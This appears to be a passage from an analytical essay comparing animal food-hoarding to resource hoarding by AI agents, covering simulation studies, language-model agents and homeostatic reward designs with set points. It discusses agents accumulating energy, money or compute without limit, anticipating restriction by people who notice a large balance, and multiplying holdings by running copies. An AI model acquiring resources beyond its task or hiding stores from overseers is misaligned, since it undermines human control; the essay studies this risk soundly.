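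The experiments fit this account fairly well. The fruit-market agents carried a surplus when the reward favored it and ate nearly everything when it did not. GPT-4o was sensitive to one sentence about a game, as expected if it learned patterns from human writing, although six trials are weak evidence.

Still, the fruit-market agents learned to hold a reserve even though they had no ancestors that starved. An agent can learn this habit during its own training if running short lowers its reward. Developers who train agents on long tasks may unintentionally create the same pressure, for example if a task fails whenever the agent runs out of budget. The essay's argument requires only that some capable systems can avoid such habits, so it does not establish how common those systems will be.

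The lack of a survival history has a second consequence, which the essay does not discuss. Natural selection gave animals limits on storage as well as the urge to store, because the fattest birds were sometimes easier to kill. An agent that learned to store from its reward, or from human writing, would not automatically learn where to stop. Breeding for output has changed dairy cattle, one of the essay's examples, so that they produce far more milk than their wild ancestors and depend on people to manage them. If this reasoning is right, artificial agents may be less likely than animals to start hoarding, but those that do may have fewer limits on how much they store.

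### Four features that decide whether the comparison holds

The bird models show which conditions limit a store, and researchers can check whether each one holds for an artificial agent. The predictions below for agents outside simulations are inferences from these models, and none of the experiments above tests them.

#### Does a larger store slow or endanger its holder?

There is a limit to how much fat a bird should carry only if each extra gram adds some danger. In the simulation by Masumori and Ikegami, moving used 2 units of energy whether an agent held 20 units or 3,000. Other agents could kill it for its energy, but they saw only its ID number and position. They could not pick out a rich victim, so the risk of attack gave agents no reason to hold less. If agents could see one another's energy, rich ones might attract more attacks, and a smaller reserve could become the better choice.

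Fat can slow a bird's escape from a hawk, but money in an account does not slow a program down. The nearest equivalent to the hawk may be people who notice a large balance and restrict the agent. This would limit how much the agent stores only if its training or reasoning led it to expect the restriction. Dunlins were heavier when peregrines were scarce, and an agent that had never been restricted for holding a large balance might similarly store more.

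#### Can others steal the store, or does it decay?

An agent's store, like a tit's hoard, stops growing when losses equal additions. An agent that adds one unit a day and loses 0.01% of its store each day would level off at 10,000 units.

Digital files and money in a bank decay slowly, so theft and decay would do little to limit how much of them an agent stores. Computing time, however, is lost when a processor sits idle. An agent could keep the benefit of an hour of computing time only by using it for something that lasts or by selling it.

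#### Is the supply predictable?

In the model of a caching tit, the best hoard was close to zero when food never varied. Similarly, an agent that receives the same allowance every day has little reason to store. An agent has more reason to store if its access sometimes disappears without warning and an interruption would damage a goal it pursues.

As with birds, the length of interruptions should matter more than their number. An agent that uses 10 units an hour needs 10 units to get through an hour's outage and 240 to get through a day's. Doubling the number of one-hour outages hardly changes how much it should store, unless the outages often come close together.

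How much an agent should store also depends on its time horizon. A store has no value to an agent after its task ends, unless its goal extends further. An agent that works on one task for an hour and then stops should run its reserve down towards the end, while a bird needs some left when it wakes the next day.

#### Did training resemble the conditions of use?

Simmons-Edler and colleagues tested their agents in arenas the agents had never seen, but the same program generated all the arenas, so the dangers were familiar. A much larger change could leave agents with a storage rule that no longer suits their surroundings, as happens to people living with abundant food. An agent that learned under frequent shortages might store far too much when supplies are secure, and one that learned amid plenty might store too little in a shortage.

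The mismatch is greater for language models, because they learned from text rather than from foraging. Words such as "energy" and "die" may bring up patterns from human writing about survival. Changing the simulation's rules and wording separately would show whether agents respond to the actual risks or to how they are described.

| Change to the simulation | If agents weigh the dangers | If agents imitate survival stories |
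|---|---|---|
| Moving uses more energy when an agent holds more | Smaller reserves | Little change |
| Stored energy shrinks by 5% a step | Smaller reserves | Little change |
| Energy sources sometimes vanish for 20 steps | Larger reserves | Little change |
| "Energy" becomes "points" and "die" becomes "stop" | No change | Smaller reserves |

Researchers would have to record how much energy agents keep after they have had the chance to spend it, rather than how much they collect. Masumori and Ikegami tried one change of wording in preliminary runs, replacing "attack and kill" with "attack", and found similar behaviour. That makes it less likely that the agents were imitating particular words, although the instructions still mentioned death.

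### Rewards with a set point

Designers can also build a limit into the reward itself. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, describe rewards based on *homeostasis*, the process by which a body keeps its temperature, water and energy near their best levels. Each internal quantity has a best level, called its *set point*. The *drive* measures how far the agent is from its set points:

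d(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|^m)^(1/n)

Here hᵢ is the current level of each quantity, hᵢ* is its set point, and m and n are numbers the designer chooses. The reward for an action is how much it reduces the drive.

Suppose an agent has only one quantity, energy, with a set point of 100. If m is 4 and n is 2, the drive is the square of the distance from 100. The table shows the reward for eating 20 units.

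| Energy before eating | Energy after eating | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80 | 1,600 | 400 | +1,200 |
| 80 | 100 | 400 | 0 | +400 |
| 90 | 110 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 100 | 120 | 0 | 400 | −400 |

A meal that is worth a lot to a hungry agent harms a full one. In ForageWorld, by contrast, extra food brought no reward or penalty, and under the rule used by Sokoloski and colleagues, being fuller always earned more reward, up to a ceiling.

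The agent must also prefer early rewards to late ones. Without that preference, the rewards along any path add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, so the agent has no reason to hurry back to its set point. If each step of delay cuts a reward by 10%, removing a drive of 400 immediately is worth 400, but removing it three steps later is worth about 292. Yoshida and colleagues explain that, with such discounting, maximizing reward is mathematically equivalent to minimizing the total deviation from the set point.

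In the earliest version of this theory, an agent's internal state changed only when the agent acted, so it could reach its set point once and never do anything again. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues, 2021) added a body that uses up its resources continuously, so the agent has to keep feeding itself.

An agent with a set point can still prepare for trouble. In one simulation that Yoshida and colleagues describe, a bell warned the agent that cold was coming, and it learned to shiver before the cold arrived. An agent can also eat before an expected loss. Suppose it knows it is about to lose 20 units. If it stays at its set point of 100, it will fall to 80, with a drive of 400. If it first eats 10 extra units, its drive will be 100 before the loss and 100 after it, a total of 200.

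The agent can also prepare for a loss that may not happen. If the chance of losing 20 units is q and the agent stores x extra units, the expected total drive is

x² + q(20 − x)² + (1 − q)x² = 2x² − 40qx + 400q

This is smallest when x = 10q, so the agent should store 10 extra units for a certain loss, 5 for an even chance of loss and 1 for a 10% chance. As the insurance hypothesis predicts for birds, the agent stores more when its supply becomes less reliable.

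Its response to rare disasters is much weaker than a bird's, however. The formula penalizes a fall to 80 only mildly, even if that fall would be fatal. A bird with a 10% chance of a deadly shortage should store enough fat to cover nearly all of the shortage, if a little extra fat is safe. The agent would also refuse a gamble that a bird should take. With 60 units, it earns 1,200 for a certain 20 units and 800 on average for an even chance of nothing or 40. If it needs 100 units to live until morning, it will die if it takes the certain option and has a 50% chance of surviving if it takes the gamble. A designer who wants the agent to survive would have to add a separate penalty for death.

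The most important gap is that Yoshida and colleagues define the drive by the agent's internal state alone, so food stored outside its body does not count toward the set point. An agent at its set point has no reason to eat more, but it does have a reason to store more, because a larger store makes a future shortfall less likely. If stored food neither decays nor creates danger, the reward gives the agent no reason to stop storing it. This follows from the formula, though Yoshida and colleagues do not discuss it.

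One possible solution is to give the external store its own set point. Yoshida and colleagues mention a proposal that people do this with money by setting financial goals. But a designer would have to account for every kind of store the agent could use, since it could hold files or credits instead of money. A penalty on everything the agent holds would cover more cases, but someone would have to measure those holdings.

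Copying creates a similar problem. If an agent with a set point of 100 units runs as 1,000 copies, each copy can be at its limit while together they hold 100,000 units.
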